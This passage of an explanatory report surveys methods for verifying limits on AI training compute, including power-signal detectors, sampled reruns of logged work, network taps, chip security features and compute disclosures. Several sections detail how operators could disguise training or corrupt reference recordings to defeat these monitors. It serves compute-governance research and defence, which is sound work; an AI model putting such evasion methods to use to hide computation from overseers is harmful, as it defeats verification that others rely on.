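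Metering an operating site's electricity can lower the verifier's upper estimate of computing from chip counts, but only if the site draws well below its maximum power. It can also reveal a large number of undeclared chips if the site draws more power than its declared equipment could use. A smaller number could go unnoticed. Depending on the overhead, 10 megawatts could run between 5,700 and 7,500 H100s at full load, and the difference of 1,800 chips is more than enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

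Meters can also help to check declared work. For example, Baker and colleagues propose counting the hours each chip was active and comparing them with the hours the declared work should have taken. The result depends on how efficient the verifier expects the operator to be. If the verifier expects 50% utilisation and an honest operator achieves 40%, a fifth of the chip-hours will be unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest the verifier could help such operators become more efficient. If the verifier instead expects 40%, an operator that secretly achieves 50% can hide a fifth of its chip-hours. At a 10-megawatt site full of H100s, that would be up to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month, nearly twice the threshold of the strictest proposed ban.

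## Telling training from permitted work by its power signal

Second-to-second changes in a site's power use might distinguish a banned training run from a busy month of customers' requests, although its total electricity use does not. A large training run makes thousands of chips work and pause together, while customers' requests arrive at irregular times. In each of four studies from 2026, detectors based on such differences found most of the training, including most of what the researchers had disguised. But three of the studies used between one and eight chips and the fourth used simulated data, so it is unknown how well such detectors would work at a real site.

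### Why training has a rhythm

Training repeats the same few steps many thousands of times. Each chip runs its share of the data through the model, then works backwards to calculate how every weight should change. The chips exchange these results over the network, update the weights and start on the next batch. In ordinary training no chip can go on until the slowest has finished, so they all compute at the same time and all wait at the same time.

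AI chips draw far more power while computing than while waiting. In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while the chips compute and 7 megawatts while they communicate. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes swings of tens of megawatts that repeat every 1 to 20 seconds. Because such swings can damage generators and transformers, the industry had studied them before anyone proposed using them for verification. Choukse and colleagues (2025) described them in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, using production data from Microsoft. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) describe having to deal with them at a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips.

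Power draw during inference also rises and falls, sometimes by a lot, but it doesn't settle on one frequency. A server handles many requests together, but requests join and leave the group at every step, and each new prompt adds a short burst of heavy computing.

A chip that trains alone doesn't wait for others, so the large power swing disappears. On a single A100 drawing about 370 watts, the training cycle changed the power by only a few watts. A fast sensor can still detect the weight update as a short dip in power, because that step depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Detectors for single chips and for whole sites therefore rely on different signals, and success with one is weak evidence that the other will work.

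### Recognising training on one chip

The chip itself is the cheapest source of data, because Nvidia's GPUs already report their power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of these readings once a second on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of their 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. They trained a random forest on this data, a classifier in which several hundred decision trees vote on the answer.

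The classifier labeled 98.2% of 30-second recordings correctly. It falsely flagged about 3% of the recordings without training, a rate that would produce nearly 90 false alarms a day for a single chip running only inference. To test the classifier on unfamiliar chips, the researchers left each GPU model out of its training data in turn. Accuracy on undisguised work was at least 99% for every model left out.

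Disguised training made up 421 of the runs. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises, retrained the classifier on them and looked for new ones that would fool it. The classifier recognised every disguise in its training data. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left each of 20 families out of the training data in turn. The average detection rate was then 92%, and five families fell below 90%. The classifier detected the hardest family, which they had designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, only 43% of the time.

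Even in that worst case, an hour of data would be enough to tell a disguised run from permitted work if the classifier flagged 43% of recordings from the disguised run and 3% of those from permitted work. But the 43% is an average over three versions of the disguise, and the classifier may miss one of them nearly every time.

The bigger problem is that the operator's own software collects the readings and could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the hardware prevents this. The chip would have to protect the readings from tampering and sign them, and the verifier would need proof that the operator had not replaced the monitoring program. Rahman and Tajdari also found a partial check, which is to compare the chip's reported power with the power drawn from the wall socket. In their test on a desktop computer, the rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts during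 ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts during some of the disguised runs. The chip's readings did not include this extra power.

An external sensor removes the need to trust the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took about ten million readings a second. Their 930 ordinary five-second recordings covered 17 open models with between 4 and 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their classifier first separates AI work from other work, then training from other AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models not used to build it, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common answer. The sensor could be much slower, since accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second.

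Another 680 recordings contained training disguised in four ways. A classifier was tested on each disguise after being trained on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the power dip during the weight update raised the lower rate to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so it may work less well on a new one.

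The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% on the four models with reported figures, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. If the same slowdown held for a large cluster, a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 H100s would take 40 to 95 days instead of 29. A determined state could accept that delay, but the verifier would have more time to detect the run.

All these recordings come from one chip, and the only inference in them is models reading prompts. They leave out the step-by-step writing of answers, which takes up much of a real server's time. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, later tried two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers on new recordings from the same type of chip. The one trained on disguises labelled every recording of prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake in only 2.4% of cases but missed the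 best-hidden training run completely. A classifier that a verifier built in its own laboratory could easily make similar errors at somebody else's data centre.

### Finding the rhythm in a whole site's power

A meter on a site's supply cable measures the total power drawn by all the chips behind it. This helps with large runs, because power swings that happen in step grow in proportion to the number of chips, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel and grow only with the square root of that number. With 10,000 chips, a synchronised swing is 10,000 times as large as on one chip, but the unrelated noise is only 100 times as large.

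*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates what such a meter would record, because companies don't share power measurements from whole sites. It takes its model of training, which is based on published measurements, from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025). In this model, the cycle repeats about once a second. Computing takes up 55 to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% for the rest. Power falls by 80% in Jensen and colleagues' example, so the simulation may understate the signal. Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and have not compared it with real recordings.

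In each simulated five-minute recording, one main job had 90% of the AI chips' peak power, and several small training jobs shared the rest. The detector had to decide whether the main job was training or inference.

The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips overheat or the network gets congested, so a detector has to follow it. The one in the study cuts the recording into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds. In each slice it measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then looks for the path through the slices that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around, a technique from sonar. The score of a recording is:

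V = max [ ΣL − λ × Σ|Δk| ] ÷ N

The maximum is over all possible paths, and N is the number of slices. L is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the power at the path's frequency and the median power across the band. Δk is the number of frequency steps the path moves from one slice to the next, and the penalty λ is 1. The detector reports training when V is above roughly 0.91, a level that only 1% of the simulated inference recordings exceed. A perfectly steady rhythm would need about 2.5 times the median power to reach it.

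When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector caught every run whose power rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% of those that drifted most. The detection rate of a simpler test, which checks for a fixed frequency, fell from 98% to 23% under moderate drift.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Meters this fast are not unusual, but operators may not have installed them. According to Ardestani and colleagues, Meta reads even critical equipment only every one to three seconds.

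Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight disguises at 46 settings. At 43 of these settings, the detector still caught at least 95% of the recordings. The strongest disguise they found hid 73% of the recordings. It did not slow the chips, but the model learned less from each computation, so the operator needed 93% more compute to get the same result. Tuning the training settings reduced the extra compute to 81%. Another disguise hid 55% of the recordings and needed 267% more compute. These compute figures come from a model with 30 million parameters trained on one A100, and may be quite different for a large model.

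Such a penalty matters more when the limit is higher. A state that badly wanted a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would hardly be deterred by paying two million dollars instead of one. For the largest runs of 2025, doubling the compute would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and tie up tens of thousands of chips for months longer.

A training run also lasts far longer than five minutes, so weak evidence can add up. For each recording, the verifier works out p, the share of permitted recordings that score at least as high. It multiplies the values of 1 ÷ (2√p) together and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A recording with a p of 1% multiplies the product by five, so five in a row are enough to raise an alarm. Any recording with a p above 25% reduces the product. In theory, the chance of a false alarm at a permitted site stays below 0.1% however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated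 days of permitted work, the method produced three false alarms.

With this rule, the verifier caught 44% of the runs under the strongest disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It caught all the runs under the more expensive disguise within six hours. But for 25 of the 200 runs under the strongest disguise, the evidence did not grow on average, so watching for more days would not have helped. A more elaborate detector did only a little better, raising the share of recordings caught from 28% to 36%.

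The detector looks for regular cycles in power use, which other work can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads with regular cycles, including a program unrelated to AI and inference requests sent at fixed intervals. Three decision rules labelled each of these loads as training at least 97% of the time. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies only to sites where permitted work is irregular. A company that processes large batches of documents overnight could repeatedly set off the alarm while doing only permitted work. The researchers suggest keeping a list of known harmless cycles for each site, but inspectors would need access to the hardware to draw it up.

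### Checking for declared work instead of training

The detectors described so far all look for training. Classifiers like Rahman and Tajdari's need examples of it, and they are least reliable against disguises missing from those examples. A verifier can avoid this problem by checking whether the chips are doing the work the operator declared. It records the declared work running on the operator's own hardware, then flags anything that differs from the recording, whether or not it looks like training. Scher and Thiergart proposed such a check in 2024, and Kimpson's study seems to be the first to test one with an external sensor.

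Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and idling. Kimpson trained the detector, an isolation forest, only on recordings of that work. It repeatedly splits the recordings at random, and gives a new recording a higher score the fewer splits it takes to separate it from the rest. The threshold is set so that 5% of a second set of recordings of declared work would exceed it. The monitor raises an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows are above the threshold, so that a single odd window doesn't trigger it.

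The detector found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference on the test day. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was 3 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already active when the episode began, which slightly weakens the result. In separate recordings, the detector also flagged at least 99.9% of the windows for each of five disguises, although it had no examples of any of them.

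The chip spent only 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours of declared work writing answers and was idle for the rest. The only false alarm came while it was idle, but 28 minutes is so little data that the true false-alarm rate while writing answers could be as high as six an hour.

The monitor's reliability depends on its reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip stood idle. Inspectors would at least know that something was wrong. The effects were worse when idle time was missing from the recordings the detector learned from but present in those that set the threshold. The threshold then rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms during declared work. A dishonest operator could cause a similar failure on purpose by including training in the recordings that set the threshold. Once training made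 up about 5% of those recordings, the monitor no longer detected the best-hidden run at all.

Inspectors would therefore have to make sure that no training takes place while they record the reference. They could also test the monitor afterwards by deliberately running some training, but it would have to resemble well-hidden training. With a corrupted reference, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so a test with ordinary training would not have revealed the problem.

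References also go out of date. Using a short reference recorded in a single session, the detector flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, compared with 11% during the rest of that run. Kimpson avoided this by recording over several days. New kinds of work are a bigger burden. The detector flagged all prompt reading when the reference left it out. A cloud company serves many models to many customers and changes its software often, and each change could mean another visit from the inspectors. Kimpson did not test how the number of reference recordings grows with the variety of work. The check seems best suited to sites that run a few fixed models, and an agreement could require some sites to work that way.

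On the same test day, a classifier trained with examples of both training and disguises also found all 188 episodes, with three false alarms in the 28 minutes of answer writing. The classifier had the advantage of learning from the chip it monitored, so the experiment doesn't show that the check against declared work is better at spotting training. The check's main advantage is that the verifier does not have to guess the disguise in advance. However, its alarms are less informative, because it also raised them almost constantly during undeclared work unrelated to AI, where the classifier stayed quiet. Kimpson compares the check's alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which justify an investigation but do not by themselves show a violation.

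### Where to put the sensor

Meta's site shows roughly how much equipment each option would need. It has 83,000 chips, with 36 in each computing rack. Its 60 main switchboards feed distribution panels rated at up to 197.5 kilowatts, which supply the racks. The rack and panel counts in the table are estimates from these figures.

| Position | Sensors to install | Who controls the readings | Access needed | Tested on |
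|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the chip | None | The operator, unless the chip protects them | A data connection | 1 to 8 chips |
| Each chip's power cable | 83,000 | The verifier | Every server | 1 chip |
| Rack | About 2,300 | The verifier, with its own meters | Every data hall | Nothing yet |
| Distribution panel | About 800 | The verifier, with its own meters | Every data hall | Nothing yet |
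| Main switchboard | 60 | The verifier, with its own meters | Electrical rooms | Simulated data |

None of the four studies gives a price for its sensors, but sixty switchboard meters taking a few readings a second would be a small expense at a site with 83,000 AI chips. Inspectors could seal the meters and visit occasionally. Fast probes on individual chips would be much harder to guard, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect they would probably need inspectors on site all the time. Operators would also object more to the probes, because other researchers have used similar measurements to work out a model's structure and even its weights. A few readings a second of the combined power of a thousand chips reveal far less.

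Site meters might be easier to introduce because grid authorities want better measurements of data centres for their own reasons. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert from the organisation that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, requires companies to act on instrumentation, among other subjects. A verifier would still need its own meter, or some way to check the company's.

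A distant meter can miss a small training run because the run's signal gets lost in the site's total power. In the simulations, training always accounted for at least 20% of the AI chips' peak power. Suppose, as in the example at the start, that a state has 300,000 declared chips split equally among eight data centres. A secret run on 10,000 chips would use about 27% of one site's chips, which is within the range the simulations covered. A run on 1,000 chips would use less than 3%. Meters on the switchboards would help, because each switchboard at Meta's site supplies only about 1,400 chips. But an operator could spread the run over many switchboards, and the verifier might then have to add up their signals.

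Measuring power at racks or panels is a compromise between measuring it at the chip and at the whole site, but the existing sensors there vary in quality. Ardestani and colleagues found that readings from the power supplies in Meta's racks are consistently higher than the power the racks use, and they correct those readings with more accurate sensors in the panels. A constant error like this matters less for finding a rhythm in the power signal than a meter that takes readings too infrequently.

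Inspectors may not need a probe on every chip. If they placed 250 probes at random among the 83,000 chips, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one was on a chip used in a secret 1,000-chip run. For a 10,000-chip run, 24 probes would give about the same chance. This works only if the operator cannot see which chips have probes, or if inspectors keep moving them.

Combining sensors looks more promising than choosing one. The chip's own readings are detailed but easy to falsify. Adding a switchboard meter, which is crude but independent, would force an operator to make any false readings agree with the meter's. Rahman and Tajdari recommend such a combination. Their wall-socket measurements, made only on a desktop computer, suggest that it would expose some attempts to disguise training.

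### Real sites, batteries and reinforcement learning

The most important missing test is a trial at a working data centre with thousands of chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham have planned a study of real training on several GPUs with an external meter, but they lack the hardware. Companies such as Meta and Microsoft already hold recordings that would settle many of the open questions. In the meantime, researchers could use public data to replace the untested model of inference in the October simulation. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) provides the power use of H100s during training, fine-tuning and inference, recorded ten times a second, and a method for scaling it up to a whole site.

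Real rhythms may also be slower than the simulated ones. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports measured swings that repeat from once a second to once every few tens of seconds, and the largest dips in a recording that Jensen and colleagues used came about 22 seconds apart. The detector searched only for rhythms that repeat at least once every three seconds or so. It could search for slower ones, but it would then need longer slices and would follow a drifting rhythm less closely.

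Power smoothing is a more serious obstacle, because operators have a legitimate reason to install it. Jensen and colleagues built a battery system for racks that turns a sudden drop in power into a gradual one lasting tens of seconds. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes capacitors that smooth power over milliseconds to seconds and site batteries that smooth it over minutes. With enough storage, a site meter would show almost constant power whatever the chips were doing. The simulations did not include this case. Kimpson and colleagues suggest adding a second meter between the battery and the chips, or one on the battery, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, inspectors need access to the racks too, and they lose the advantage of needing only 60 meters.

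Meta's solution would be harder to get around. Its engineers smooth the load with software that runs on the chips themselves. Ardestani and colleagues report that this completely removed the training pulses at a large cluster and slowed the work by less than 3%, a far smaller penalty than that of any effective disguise in the four studies. A meter closer to the chips would not detect the pulses, because they are gone from the chips' own power use. A detector might still pick up variations too small to matter to the grid, but nobody has published a test on smoothed data. An agreement could require operators to switch such software off from time to time, if they had another way to protect the grid.

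Asynchronous training, in which the chips do not wait for each other, is another gap because it would weaken the common rhythm that a site meter relies on. In one simulated version, detection ranged from 47% to 100% depending on the decision rule. Methods for splitting a run among distant sites may cause similar problems, since they make the chips communicate less often.

Reinforcement learning may turn out to matter most, but none of the four studies included it. In this kind of training, a model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Much of the work is writing answers, which is inference. Developers may also use separate chips for writing answers and adjusting weights, in which case most of the chips would show only ordinary inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the power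 signals of training and inference may become harder to separate as the two grow more alike.

Checking against declared work would not necessarily solve this. If an operator declares that its chips generate answers for customers, chips generating answers for training could match that declaration perfectly. Only the weight updates would look different, and they might happen on a small group of chips or at another site. The verifier would have to inspect the work itself to find out what the answers were for.

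## Checking declared data centres without exposing their secrets

The surest way to learn what a chip has been doing is to read the code and data it used and repeat part of the work. But operators most want to keep their code, data and model weights from rivals. Researchers have designed checks in which machines examine the secret material and inspectors receive only the verdict. Most of the components exist in some form, but nobody has built a complete system. Estimates of how long this would take range from several months for single devices to five years for a system that could verify rules on what data centres compute.

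### Logs, hashes and snapshots

The operator keeps a log of every job, recording which chips ran it, when, and with what code, model and data. The verifier confirms that the entries are true, adds up the chip-hours they account for, and works out whether the remaining hours would be enough for a banned training run. Scher and Thiergart call this check compute accounting.

The verifier can hold the operator to this log without reading it. For each entry, the verifier receives a hash, a short string calculated from the entry. Nobody can reconstruct the entry from its hash, but changing a single character of the entry gives a different hash. If the operator later produced a more innocent-looking version, its hash would not match the one the verifier already had.

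For training, the log includes snapshots of the model's weights saved at intervals. To check the work between two snapshots, a trusted machine loads the earlier one, repeats the declared training steps on the declared data, and compares the result with the later one. To check inference, the machine repeats a request with the declared model and compares the answers. Baker and colleagues credit the idea of rerunning random segments to Hengrui Jia and colleagues in 2021 and to Yonadav Shavit, who proposed it in 2023 for checking compliance with rules on large training runs. They warn that an operator might be able to fabricate records that pass a simple rerun, so the verifier would need further tests of the data and code.

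### How many reruns are enough

Repeating all the work would take as many chips as the original, so the verifier reruns a random sample. If a fraction f of the work segments is false and the verifier reruns n of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a state has 300,000 declared chips, trains secretly on some of them, and logs false work for those chips. The table gives the chance that the verifier picks at least one false segment from the period of secret training.

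| Reruns | Secret run on 10,000 chips | Secret run on 1,000 chips | Secret run on 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 28% | 3% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 96% | 28% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% | 96% |

The number of reruns needed to detect a given false share does not depend on the size of the fleet. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 random checks would detect a false share of 0.1% with 96% confidence at a site of any size. But a violation of fixed size is a smaller share of a larger fleet, so catching it takes more reruns. If the United States had 16 million H100-equivalents, as the estimates above imply for the end of 2025, a month-long secret run on 1,000 of them would be one part in 16,000. The verifier would need about 48,000 reruns that month for a 95% chance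 of catching it. Even so, 67 chips could do them all if each segment were one chip-hour and the reruns went as fast as the original.

The formula assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment. If a rerun exposes one only half the time, the verifier needs to rerun twice as many segments. The operator must also hand over the hashes before learning which segments the verifier will pick.

Even when reruns match, an operator could be running its declared jobs more efficiently than the verifier expects and using the time saved for hidden work. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, suggests that detailed reruns could leave less room for this, because they can confirm how the operator grouped requests and divided the work among chips.

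Reruns could also expose some of the reinforcement learning that power sensors would miss. Updating the weights takes chip time, and if an operator logged that time as serving customers, a rerun could reveal the false entry. But if the updates happened at an undeclared site, the declared site's log could be accurate, and reruns could miss the training.

### Getting the same result twice

A rerun may not match the original result even when the operator has declared the work honestly. A chip rounds its results as it calculates, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many requests the chip handled together. If one in a thousand reruns of honestly declared work failed for such reasons, 48,000 reruns a month would produce 48 false alarms. Tolerating small differences would avoid most of them, but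 it would also let someone smuggle out information hidden in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest remaining gap in their design.

The better solution is to make reruns match exactly. Cankaya argues that the operator only has to record the chip type, weights, software versions, division of work and number of requests handled together, and that only the last of these changes during inference. Cankaya has shown this on a model with about four billion parameters, using software that imitates the original chip's rounding. The software is a proof of concept that nobody has optimised for speed. One expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that imitating an AI chip in software takes about 10,000 times as much computing power as using the chip. At that rate, the job for 67 chips would need the equivalent of 670,000.

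Using the same type of chip would avoid this problem, but the verifier may not trust a chip that the other side designed. Cankaya proposes adding a small, simple device that the verifier does trust. This device sends the inputs to the fast chip and compares the chip's output with the result the operator declared. It never sends the declared result to the chip, so a sabotaged chip could not copy it.

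### Network taps

A log covers only what the operator chose to record. Network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, give the verifier an independent record. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use them. Deutsche Börse, for example, has used 60 taps to record trading traffic in Frankfurt.

Cankaya and colleagues would put taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap removes parts of each message that could carry hidden signals, sends the message on at a fixed time, and calculates its hash. Only the hashes go to the verifier. A passive splitter, essentially two fused glass fibres, gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else has left the building. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data for a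 private check.

When the tap needs random numbers, each side commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them, so neither side can choose the outcome. Each side has to trust its own devices and the optical parts, which both can inspect, but the two sides don't have to trust the same chip.

Taps at the boundary are meant to stop an operator from taking the results of secret work out of the building or selling answers from a secretly trained model, because the declared work would not explain that traffic. Everything else that could carry a signal, including radio waves and power cables, needs separate monitoring. Boundary taps do not show what happens inside. Taps between the chips would monitor training more directly but would have to handle far more data. Baker and colleagues think the strongest version would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary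 hardware close to the chips.

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that the initial cost of taps at a data centre's boundary would be less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre, and that of optical taps inside it roughly 0.2 to 1.5%. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, the boundary taps for a one-gigawatt site would cost under $4 million and the internal taps between $76 million and $570 million.

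An agreement could also limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links would carry enough data to answer text requests but too little for a group to join a large training run efficiently. Inspectors would have to check the cabling but would not need to see any code. But developers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so the permitted speed would have to fall over time.

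### Chips that report on their own work

Chips could produce the evidence themselves by combining secure boot with confidential computing to create signed records of every job. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of the chip, hides the data from the chip's owner, and signs the result to prove which program produced it. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried it for private safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. A related feature, described in the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, already lets a chip prove that it is a genuine Nvidia product with current security updates.

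Chip features offer the most detailed view of the work, but their security is doubtful. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Companies can fix some flaws with software, but hardware flaws usually remain until the chip is replaced. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

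The origin of the chips is also a problem for an agreement between rivals. China would have to trust reports from chips designed by an American company, and the United States would have to trust reports from Huawei's. Cankaya notes that researchers have shown how a factory could sabotage a chip so that the change is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. In a working paper, Cankaya therefore advises the field to give very low priority to AI chips that both sides can trust.

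A compromise is to attach a separate security processor to each AI chip. Researchers call these devices flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the devices could prove how much compute and data a training run used and how many parameters the model had, but they would provide no information about data centres that lack them.

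### Six layers of evidence

No single instrument is reliable enough, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence. If fully developed, each layer would address every part of the problem: whether sites declare their work accurately, whether that work follows the rules, whether known sites also do undeclared work, and whether hidden sites exist.

| Layer | Evidence it provides | What exists | What is missing |
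|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of each chip's work | Secure boot and confidential computing, with known weaknesses | Stronger designs and perhaps millions of new chips |
| Network taps | A record of the data that chips exchange | Commercial taps for other uses | Taps that both sides have vetted, methods of analysis, trusted computers |
| Physical sensors | Power use and other measurements, compared with reruns | Meters and laboratory tests | Vetted sensors, better estimates of expected power use, trusted computers |
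| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Well-tested models in other fields | Knowledge of how well they work against a state |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff say | Inspectors' experience in other fields | Knowledge of how often staff can lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, hacking | Intelligence agencies | Evidence that third countries can check |

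The cameras and inspections that help to count chips also support these layers. Tamper-evident cameras, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses, can show whether anyone has touched the monitoring equipment. Inspectors can look for hidden rooms while a building is under construction. In nuclear inspections, the host's representatives accompany the inspectors throughout to protect other secrets.

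The three layers that depend on people could start soonest. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a secret project of similar size would have many potential informants. The number of people needed may fall as AI systems do more of the work.

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, but some depend on the same things. Taps and physical sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their data, so a flaw in those computers would weaken both. A state that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and part of its rivals' intelligence. If each layer missed half of all violations, six independent layers would together miss 1.6%, but they would miss 12.5% if overlap made them equivalent to only three independent layers.

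### A data centre that both sides trust

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the tests on the operator's code and weights in a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. The operator's data centre would produce hashes of its work, and the operator would later send selected data, encrypted, to the neutral site. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the hashes and run the verifier's tests, and only the results would leave. The hashes could come from confidential computing in the chips, from monitored network equipment, or from both as independent checks.

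Harack and colleagues estimate that focused work could produce and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI compute. For rules on data-centre computing as a whole, they judge that verification would not work if it began today but would after five years of serious effort, though elsewhere they say "a few years". The estimate of several months does not cover the whole system, because they list a realistic plan for the neutral data centre among the research still to be done.

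These conclusions rest on the pessimistic assumptions that training would work well across many small sites, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that the agreement would apply even to military and intelligence uses. Those assumptions make the estimate more useful for a treaty between rivals, but it still depends on governments paying for the work and opening their data centres.

Cankaya would put the trusted computers inside the operator's building, so that secret data would not leave even in encrypted form. At least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, would run the same test, and the verdict would leave the building only if the clusters agreed. The equipment might fit into three server racks. But each monitored site would need its own set, which would give the verifier more places to steal secrets from and the operator more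 places to guard.

### Prototypes in 2026

Prototypes exist for separate parts of these schemes. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their tap in software at 39 megabits per second, about 2,500 times slower than a typical link at the edge of a data centre. Other researchers have shown that a programmable network switch can do the message-cleaning at full speed. They expect a hardware demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. It could consist of one AI server, one tap and one machine for reruns.

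Amodo Design, an engineering company, is testing taps on fast optical links and has published first experiments on wiping memory. In a memory wipe, the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for random parts of it. If the machine returns them all quickly enough, it had no room for anything else, such as a hidden model. Two researchers, Hausenloy and Li, have built a tool with Anthropic's Claude that uses a chip's power, temperature and memory data to judge whether the chip was training a model. These experiments are early, and nobody has yet tested a complete system against a skilled team trying to defeat it.

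Zero-knowledge proofs could one day replace the trusted computers. They let an operator prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. In a published test that Cankaya cites, one A100 chip needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens (fragments of text) through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 3,000 checks would take one chip four weeks, which is already affordable for a small model. However, the method does not yet reproduce the rounding of real AI chips, and it normally reveals the model's design.

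### Disclosing how companies divide their compute

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (November 2026) proposes a more modest first step, in which AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to research, safety work and customers, and outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can observe is divided as reported, and that the company uses no other compute. Lifland argues that almost any slowdown short of switching off the chips needs both checks, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored hardware.

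*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a procedure in which a company logs each job with its user, chip type, chip-hours, model and data, and records whether customers' conversations later feed into training. The company then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to separate work that makes AI more capable from other work, and estimates how much compute was idle. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with short descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it says do not advance capabilities. An auditor checks the result.

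In Dean and Larsen's example, research that advances capabilities takes up 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. Such disclosures would supply the measurements for a cap on research compute, which the earlier treaty proposals lack. But Dean and Larsen concede that they cannot define capabilities work precisely, and a company under pressure would have reason to call its research something else. The auditor would also have no conversations to read from customers who pay to have nothing stored.

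They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That is precise enough to distinguish 66% from 20%, but much too coarse for the strictest proposed ban on training. If the 6% refers to all of a company's compute, a company with a million H100s could misreport 60,000 of them, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve hours.

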